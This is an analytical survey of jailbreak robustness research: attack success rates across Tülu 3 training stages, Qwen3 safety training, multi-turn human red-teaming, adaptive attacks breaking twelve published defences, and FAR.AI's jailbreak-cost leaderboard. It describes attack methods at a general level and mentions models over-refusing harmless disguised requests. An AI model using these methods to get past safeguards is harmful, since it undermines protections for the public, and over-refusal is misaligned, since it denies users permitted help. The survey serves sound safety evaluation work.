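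### The four stages of Tülu 3

The clearest test uses Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024, *Tülu 3*) started with Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. They released the model after each stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four 8-billion-parameter versions with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps and, in brackets, the teraFLOPs needed to reach 50%.

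| Stage | Template attacks | Iterative rewriting | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% (9.2) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (59.3) |
| After SFT | 50% (52.4) | 42% (never) | 31% (never) |
| After DPO | 67% (40.9) | 75% (79.9) | 52% (521.2) |
| After RLVR | 90% (25.7) | 79% (72.4) | 54% (503.6) |

A base model has had no training to refuse, so its 100% attack success rate reflects ordinary compliance more than successful jailbreaking. SFT greatly improved resistance to all three attacks, but DPO reversed much of that improvement. RLVR had a clear effect only on template attacks. Its effect on rewriting and gradient-based search was about as large as the margins of error.

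The finished model is therefore only ten percentage points better than the base model against templates, although an attacker needs nearly three times as much compute to reach 50% success. If all requests were equally easy to break, the template figures would imply per-attempt success rates of about 7% after SFT, 10% after DPO and 21% after RLVR. Allowing ten attempts makes these differences look much bigger.

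The pattern held on a second test set, JailbreakBench, where template attacks succeeded on 51%, 73% and 88% of requests after the three stages, respectively. Some of JailbreakBench's requests came from HarmBench, so this confirmation isn't fully independent.

Better confirmation comes from the developers, Lambert and colleagues, who used a different judge and one answer per prompt. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 88.3% of a set of 300 template jailbreaks after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR, the final stage. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 93.7%, 69.0% and 67.7%. Refusals fell sharply at the DPO stage in both models, but RLVR lowered them by a further 7.7 percentage points in the smaller model and only 1.3 in the larger. Refusals of plain harmful requests stayed between 94% and 99% throughout, so testing only those requests would have revealed little of this decline.

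None of these stages is RLHF with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Tülu 3's dedicated safety examples, including disguised requests, were used in the SFT stage, and the final stage rewarded correct mathematics and precise instruction-following. The reversal is therefore evidence that later training for other purposes can undo safety training, but not that training on human preferences about harm makes a model easier to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to narrow preference data and all-or-nothing rewards, but they didn't test either explanation.

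Another experiment supports the idea that general-purpose preference training reduces refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one model that were trained on different data in the last stretch of pretraining and then went through the same SFT and DPO. The branch that finished pretraining on safety-related data started DPO with a lower refusal rate than the branch that finished on web text, but its rate fell less during DPO. How much a given DPO stage reduces refusals therefore depends partly on what the model learned before.

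Later training stages can also improve safety. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning model's safety score on HarmBench requests rose from 67.8 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO and 75.4 at the end of training. Tülu 3 had started at 98 on requests of this kind, so its score had little room to rise and more room to fall.

### How much one set of checkpoints can tell us

Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated every attack with ten random seeds, and their margins of error are mostly one to three percentage points. They did not retrain Tülu 3 for each seed, so the margins reflect variation between attack runs but not between training runs.

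Chance in training can considerably affect how often a model breaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave Tülu 3's safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, which covered 25 collections of pretraining data. They trained each model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models. The order of the examples accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often models broke, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the choice of pretraining data for 49%, all with wide margins of error.

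Which jailbreaks work depends even more on the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their success rates prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for two from different runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run in just 27% of comparisons.

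All four versions of Tülu 3 share a single pretraining run, which removes the largest source of differences between them. For the same reason, the exact figures may not apply to another base model, especially since they come from only eight templates.

Another weakness is the judge, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. In the rewriting attack it saw the reworded request but not the original goal, so an attack could count as a success even if the rewording had made the request harmless. One of the successes printed in the paper appears to be such a case. Some of the successes behind the 79% figure for the finished Tülu 3 are probably false positives, but the results on template attacks agree with those of Lambert and colleagues, so the judge is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

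### Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B

Tülu 3's later stages had other aims, but Alibaba's Qwen team gave a finished chat model, Qwen3-4B, more reinforcement learning specifically to make it resist harmful and adversarial prompts. The feedback came from other models, not from people. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one model scored each answer's helpfulness, and a safety classifier then capped the score at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The refusal penalty was meant to keep the model from refusing too often. When the team rewarded safety alone, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe, but it refused 96.6% of the test prompts.

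In the developer's own tests, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to one judge and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to another. The 2,210 test prompts, nearly all of them harmful, came from WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the training prompts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues got a much less flattering picture:

| Attack | HarmBench, before → after | JailbreakBench, before → after | TeraFLOPs to 50% on HarmBench |
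|---|---|---|---|
| Template attacks | 86% → 83% | 83% → 84% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| Iterative rewriting | 98% → 75% | 96% → 74% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
| Gradient-based search | 36% → 67% | 28% → 63% | never → 189.0 |

The extra training clearly helped against rewriting, made almost no difference against templates and left the model much more vulnerable to gradient-based search. Ehghaghi and colleagues state in the abstract that safety training raised the total effort an attacker needs, which is true of two of the three attacks. They suggest that the results differ because the training used prompts in ordinary language, while gradient-based search finds strings that look nothing like ordinary language.

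Part of the gap between the developer's results and these comes from the number of attempts. If 13.5% of answers are unsafe, as rated by the stricter of Qwen's two judges, at least one of ten independent attempts on a request would succeed about 77% of the time, close to the 75% for rewriting.

The judge may also have misgraded some of the safety-trained model's answers because of their style. Since refusals lowered its reward, this model refuses only about 5% of prompts and usually tries to answer bad requests safely. The judge is instructed to count an answer as safe only if it refuses outright or sticks to a clearly harmless reading of the request. A small judge could easily mark some careful answers as failures, which would lower the safety-trained model's score more than the original's. Having people read a sample of answers from both models would help check this, especially for the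 jump from 36% to 67%.

The benefit also varied by type of harm. Under template attacks, the computing needed to reach 50% risk differed about fivefold between harassment, the best-protected category, and cybercrime, the worst. For some categories the safety-trained model was actually easier to exploit than the original on a second measure, "average efficiency", which is meant to capture the risk an attacker gains per unit of computing. (The printed formula divides the area under the risk-compute curve by the total computing, which yields a plain average of risk, so it doesn't match the units in the tables.)

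The paper is inconsistent about which categories got worse. Its text lists cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological harm, and puts misinformation among the biggest improvements. The figure caption lists cybercrime, illegal activities and misinformation. Only cybercrime and illegal activities are on both lists, so only those two are safe to cite as having worsened. Disinformation was among the areas that improved most on JailbreakBench, which supports the text's version, but that test set defines its categories differently.

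### Preference training and imitation

In Tülu 3, the version trained only on examples was the most robust. A 2025 journal article by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, seems to find the reverse. The researchers used gradient-based search to find strings of the same kind, which they call adversarial triggers, and tried them on 13 open models. Six of the 13 had safety training with RLHF or DPO: two versions each of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and Starling.

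Triggers found on models without preference training worked on several other models of that kind, but almost never on the six preference-trained ones. The average rise in attack success rate (ASR) over the plain request was close to zero for all six. Searching for triggers directly on a preference-trained model also often failed. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, searches of up to 24 hours produced an average rise of only 4 points.

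Meade and colleagues also attacked models that had learned to refuse only from examples. Several looked nearly as safe as the preference-trained models on plain requests. One of them started from the Llama 2 base model and learned to imitate the answers of Llama 2's chat version. After 100 steps of search, triggers had raised the ASR of the example-trained models by 40 points or more but had not raised that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Training a model to imitate a robust model's refusals doesn't make it equally robust, at least against this attack.

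Preference training is not the only possible cause of this large difference, because the models also differed in the amount and kind of safety data they were trained on. Llama 2's chat model had been through repeated rounds of human attack and retraining, while some of the example-trained models were trained on only a few hundred safety demonstrations.

Meade and colleagues ran one comparison that avoids this problem, the only one that isolates the training method. They trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same human-preference dataset, once with SFT and once with DPO. Triggers succeeded against both versions equally fast and about equally often, so preference training showed no advantage. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly, and they may be right.

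I don't think the two studies conflict. In one, the resistant models had extensive safety training that included preference data. In the other, the models were trained on safety examples first, and the preference training that followed was mostly for other purposes.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also used a weaker search. They stopped after ten steps, whereas Meade and colleagues ran about 1,730 on average, so the 31% for Tülu 3 after SFT might not have held under a longer search.

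When the preference data is about safety, DPO does well against known jailbreaks. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares several safety methods on three base models and finds that two template attacks succeeded least often against the DPO models. Further training on harmless data weakened the DPO models the most, raising their attack success rate by 27 points on average, but they still did better than the others. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares DPO with training a model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. DPO often reduced jailbreaks by as much or more, but it also reduced helpfulness more.

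### Two RLHF methods compared

Studies that vary RLHF itself are scarcer. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared two forms of it with the same training setup. The older one, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It adjusts the weight on harm as training proceeds. The new method fixes that weight and maximises

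$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(J_C(\theta),0\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ is the fixed weight. It also replaces the cost model. Safe RLHF's version learns partly from comparisons, so it can score a harmless answer as unsafe merely because it lost to an even more harmless one. The new cost model learns from 2,500 answers with a simple label of safe or unsafe.

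The theorem behind the name "Certifiable" guarantees only that the best possible solution exceeds the cost limit by at most a small amount if $\lambda$ is large enough. That limit applies to an average score from the cost model, so the theorem gives no guarantee about any single jailbreak.

In the main jailbreak test, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe answers on 120 new prompts and the new method gave 14. The comparison was not independent, because the judge was the cost model that had supplied the new method's training signal. Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness score had the same flaw.

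In a smaller but more convincing experiment, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations of cost model and objective and had people judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers the judges considered safe.

| | Safe RLHF's objective | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New cost model | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Changing the objective alone added about 6 points and changing the cost model alone added about 11, but changing both added nearly 30. The choice of RLHF method can evidently matter a great deal. All four models had RLHF, so the table doesn't measure what RLHF adds over SFT. The prompts came from the team's own collection, which mixes jailbreaks with ordinary requests and also supplied the training data for the new cost model, giving the new method an advantage. When people compared the two methods' answers to 1,172 prompts side by side,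 they found the new method's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, a much narrower lead than 98 to 14.

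## Tests with attacks that training did not cover

In other experiments, researchers attack a trained model or defence, without modifying it, in a way its developers probably didn't prepare for. Comparing the success rates of familiar and unfamiliar attacks shows how far the protection extends, though outsiders usually have to guess which attacks the developers had prepared for.

Protection from safety training carries over much better to new harmful requests than to new attacks, which change how a request is made. Xu and colleagues tested models on harmful requests that were very unlikely to have appeared in training. Newer models improved on older ones by 36.0% on these requests and by 40.2% on HarmBench, so most of the gain carried over.

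### The "Jailbroken" study of 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Jailbroken* (2023). They sent 32 requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in 30 formats, including the plain request as a control. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, with half adapted from Ganguli and colleagues' collection. The developers already knew these requests, so only the attacks could be new. The researchers read every answer and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

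| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Four popular role-play prompts from a sharing site | 0–75% | 0–9% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Three combinations of simple techniques | 56–94% | 66–84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Claude is the clearest comparison because there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Role-play prompts that worked well on GPT-4 got almost nothing from Claude, but the combined attacks worked about as well on both. (The paper's text gives a 0% success rate for all role-play attacks on Claude, while its table lists one at 9%.) Claude also refused a harmless control request inside one of these role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to recognise the role-play format more than the harm.

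Wei and colleagues call the last row an adaptive attack, but it counts a success whenever any of 28 fixed attacks worked on a request. They set the models' randomness to zero, so the 100% comes from trying different attacks, not from repeating the same one. On 317 further requests, which neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly, at least one of just three of these attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

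Putting a request in an unfamiliar format was not enough by itself to get past safety training. Several simple disguises never worked on Claude, and encoded requests succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the model couldn't decode them. Wei and colleagues attribute the attacks that did work to conflicts between a model's goals and to safety training that covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining.

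Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that combining techniques also worked on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, raising attack success from 14.3% to 71.4%. These percentages represent one and five of seven categories of harm, on a single model.

### Human attackers over several turns

Most automated attacks send a single message, but chatbot users can keep talking. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had professional red-teamers hold whole conversations with four defended versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

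Three of the defences were trained into the model. RR, also known as circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity so that harmful answers break down. LAT, or latent adversarial training, trains the model to stay safe when that activity is disturbed. DeRTa trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer. The fourth, Gray Swan's closed model Cygnet, uses circuit breaking and also detects harmful content. When it detects such content, its chat interface ends the conversation. None of the four methods is RLHF.

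The team used 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request. Each had 30 minutes and no information from the others. They saw only the model's answers and could choose among three randomness settings. The table compares their success with that of six automated attacks.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
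| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

The abstract reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. In these tests, only LAT and Cygnet fit that description. People succeeded less often against RR, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. Human attackers did far better than software against every defence except DeRTa, and automated results poorly predicted which defences would resist people. Cygnet looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but human attackers broke it more often.

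Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material. The rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, and a successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

The experiment changed several things at once. The attackers were people instead of programs, they could send several messages instead of one, and more than one person could try the same request. Nobody repeated the test with people limited to a single message, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the longer conversations. The grading probably didn't inflate the human results, because a reviewer and then an automated judge had to confirm each success.

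A bigger weakness is that the red-teamers didn't attack ordinary Llama 3 under the same conditions, so the study shows that people can break these defences but not how much the defences slowed them down. One red-teamer thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another found it stronger than most models they had worked with.

The team also tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 questions about biology that could be misused, the six automated attacks together recovered answers to 25.6%, and human red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2%. The human attacks took far more work. The red-teamers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, found 30 minutes too short and spent 240 hours in total.

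### Attackers built to beat a particular defence

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

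Their reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write jailbreak prompts. This attacker model has had no safety training, and it receives the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. In each session, it proposes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and then proposes another, for five rounds. It completes 32 sessions for each request, or 160 attempts, and training makes it more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Part of the score is the probability the target model assigns to the desired harmful text, a figure that users of an ordinary chat interface can't see.

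Only three of the 12 defences work by training the model:

- Circuit Breakers, the only one of the three aimed mainly at jailbreaks, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.
- Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had reported 2% attack success on a fixed test. A search that repeatedly mutated and selected prompts raised this to 96%.
- StruQ, also a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried.

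Li and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers under the name RR. On requests from the same benchmark, six standard automated attacks together succeeded against it 8.3% of the time, human attackers 51.7%, and an attacker trained against it 100%. The two studies used different procedures, so the exact differences between these rates mean little, but the same training method can evidently look excellent or useless depending on the attacker.

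The other nine defences don't change the model's training. Three add instructions to the prompt. Two of these, both designed to stop prompt injection, had let through as few as 1% of attacks on fixed tests but failed more than 95% of the time against the search attack. The third, a jailbreak defence, failed 96% to 98% of the time. Four are separate filters. Three of these failed more than 90% of the time, and the most resistant, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The last two, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know its design and 95% against one who did. Attackers made a model protected by Data Sentinel do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

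Only two of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were built mainly to stop jailbreaks, and only one of those two trains the model. Citing all 12 therefore overstates the evidence on jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people between them defeated every challenge, but all the challenges were prompt injections.

The study doesn't establish how much computing and time a successful attack needs. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how long it lasts. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That's a fair standard for a claim of security, but a defence that delays an attacker by a day may still be worth having.

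Nasr and colleagues had seen this pattern in image recognition, where models trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed against new ones. Only training that generated new attacks as it ran made models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack it generated.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a contrasting result for a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads (the parts of the network that relate words to one another) to strengthen or weaken. When the harmful examples in its training were all plain requests, with no jailbreaks, the defence still rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten and gradient-based jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.58%. Both versions refused about 10% of prompts in a test of over-refusal.

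So protection can extend to classes of attack absent from training. But *AttentionSwitch* might not withstand an attacker trained specifically against it, given what happened to Circuit Breakers.

### How much models differ under known attacks

A fixed list of attacks can show that a model is insecure, but it can't establish that a model is secure. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 520 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then disguised in six well-known ways. A safety classifier judged the answers. The eight include two models counted twice, once with reasoning mode and once without.

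| Model | Safe answers, plain requests | Safe answers, known attacks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 13.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, reasoning | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% | 59.4 |
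| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8% | 21.7% | 33.1 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are five points apart on plain requests and 51 points apart under attack. A high refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks, even old ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat is the most resistant model here and one of the oldest, so newer models aren't always more resistant.

The two reasoning modes did worse than the same models without reasoning, so reasoning at length evidently doesn't protect a model by itself. OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had specifically trained o1-preview to reason about a safety policy.

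Results also differed widely between the six attacks included in the average. Pangu-Embedded-7B without reasoning gave safe answers to 98.5% of requests disguised as poetry but only 63.1% of those that pushed it to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase.

Some of the resistance is probably indiscriminate and may come from refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, as with Claude v1.3 and role-play. On XSTest, which was built to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 83.4% of requests when they came in the same disguises, and Qwen3-8B refused 42.8%.

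Simple defences can score well against a fixed list of attacks and still be breakable. In Wang and colleagues' test, which used such a list, a short system prompt telling Qwen3-8B that it was a safe and harmless assistant raised its share of safe answers under attack from 75.6% to 98.8%. The prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed lists.

### What an update fixed and what it missed

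Developers keep updating their models, so a single test may happen when a model is unusually resistant or vulnerable to attack. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024.

After users of GPT-3.5 began to get a newer version of the model on 16 February, every attack but one succeeded less often. Handwritten role-play prompts and most disguises, such as encoding the request, largely stopped working. The attacks that held up best were two kinds of iterative rewriting and a method that automatically varies handwritten prompts.

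GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and its results barely changed. A change in the researchers' judge or procedure would probably have affected both models, so the GPT-3.5 update likely caused the fall. Because OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed, the fall can't be attributed to RLHF or any other particular method.

The same division appears across models. Chu and colleagues tried 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the three handwritten prompts succeeded 0% of the time, and the two rewriting attacks succeeded 41% and 43% of the time. But the model answered 39% of the questions without any jailbreak, because many of them are mild. Rewriting therefore added almost nothing overall. The handwritten prompts made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, which also suggests that it reacts to the jailbreak wording itself.

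The rewriting attacks look more dangerous on clearly harmful questions. Llama 3.1 answered none of the set's ten questions about illegal activities when they were asked plainly or with a handwritten prompt. The two rewriting attacks succeeded on these questions 50% and 17% of the time. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but this comparison is more informative than the overall average because the model refused these questions when they were asked plainly.

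### Whether worst-case attackers matter

Unlike the attackers in these experiments, most people who misuse a chatbot don't train a language model to break one particular defence and have never worked as professional red-teamers. A 100% success rate in these experiments therefore doesn't mean that a casual attacker will succeed every time. Nasr and colleagues say that filters they broke can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

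There is good evidence that once one person finds a jailbreak technique, others can copy it. A role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 came from a public sharing site, and using it required no skill. Attacks can also work on models they were not developed for. Chu and colleagues took prompts developed against Vicuna and tried them unchanged on eight other models. For questions about illegal activities, average success rose from 3% without a jailbreak to 26% with the copied prompts.

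Copying has limits, though. On those questions, the copied prompts succeeded 51% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, 6% on Llama 3 and never on Llama 2. Chang and colleagues found that even among models with identical safety training, the best template for one was often not the best for another. Some attacks are also hard to pass on as text. A red-teamer who adapts each message to the model's last answer can teach the general approach, but the next person still needs some skill to use it.

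Worst-case tests show whether a determined attacker can get through. That possibility matters most when a single success could do great harm or when many people could use one working prompt. The success rates in these tests are a poor estimate of how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

Sharing a jailbreak also reveals it to the developer, who can train against it. The harm a shared jailbreak does depends partly on how quickly the developer does this. The three handwritten prompts in Chu and colleagues' test were already among the most popular on the sharing site in April 2023, when Wei and colleagues collected them. The update that largely stopped them on GPT-3.5 came ten months later.

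## Independent tests of deployed models

Outside testers usually attack the finished service a developer sells, so they rarely know which of its defences caused a refusal. Their tests are therefore a good guide to how hard a model is to misuse in practice, but show little about how much RLHF contributed. They have a clear advantage over system cards because the same people can run the same attacks on competing companies' models.

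### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its first public review of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked. The jailbroken models' answers to forbidden questions were about as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

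Some newer systems took much longer to break. AISI compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long.

That ratio comes from two models and one kind of misuse, which AISI describes as among the most heavily defended. The two times also measure different work, because the expert found and applied a public jailbreak on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. Part of the increase therefore reflects how well each developer had defended against published attacks, and a new attack on the older model might have taken longer than 10 minutes.

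Progress was much weaker elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be far easier to break on subjects other than biology. Models also answered a few harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, either. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition targeted AI agents, so the figure may not carry over exactly to chatbots. AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

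In 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards still allowed it to help develop working exploits. The finding doesn't include an attack time, so it can't be compared with the figures of 10 minutes and seven hours.

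### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, wanted to compare the price of breaking different models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They first collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three are ways of presenting the harmful request, and 44 are additions such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message.

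The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. None of these attacks adapted to the model's answers, because running adaptive attacks at this scale would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore doesn't cover the kind of attack that was most effective in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area had 72 requests. Half were technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. To save money, the researchers tested each combination in three stages:

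1. They tried it on eight requests in an area and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again required a success rate of at least 50%.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeeded, which means 54 requests. (Elsewhere they give the threshold as more than 75%, which would mean 55.)

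A universal jailbreak on this leaderboard may therefore work in only one of the five areas.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated lower bound) |

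The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. The expert hadn't tailored their combinations to any model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's attacks mostly worked best in the same areas as the random attacks did. Random testing therefore seems a decent way to find where a model is weak, but it badly understates how vulnerable the model is to an experienced attacker.

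Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to grade the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and checked its grades against 600 human-labelled answers. The model wrongly graded 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts in the table are probably too low. It missed a third of the successes in biology and 11% in cyber, so a count of zero is less certain in biology. Nobody checked systematically whether the harmful answers were correct.

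FAR.AI claimed more in its publicity than its data support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". Timm and colleagues report $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area, and they found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

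FAR.AI calculated the average costs of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. This implies total search costs of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who picks combinations at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests the combination on 103 requests in all, enough to be reasonably sure that it works as often as required. The expected cost is

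$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\,\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\,r$$

- $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, based on the length of the text and the developer's prices.
- $K_1=8$ is the number of attempts in the quick screen, $K=103$ is the number in the full test, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the screen. The square bracket is therefore the average number of attempts spent on each combination.
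- $n$ is the number of combinations tested, and $w_v$ is the probability that combination $v$ passes both the screen and the full test. Dividing $n$ by the sum of these probabilities gives the expected number of combinations an attacker must try.
- $r$ corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, because such jailbreaks are harder to stumble on.

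On this estimate, a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area and excluding biology. The models' order by cost stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions, but the order of the areas is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post lists cyber as Grok's cheapest area, at $24 per jailbreak, whereas under the formula it is chemical weapons.

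If no combination works, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues then use a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance of drawing $n$ combinations and finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

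After 1,000 failures, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. An attacker choosing combinations at random would then need at least about 330 tries on average. In the formula, this means replacing the sum with 3. Multiplying the average number of tries by the cost of testing each combination gives the lower bound, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200.

FAR.AI takes this to mean that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would almost certainly have to spend at least that much to find it. But the calculation gives a minimum only for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. It also applies only to random searches using FAR.AI's building blocks, and someone who adapts the attack to the model's answers might spend much less.

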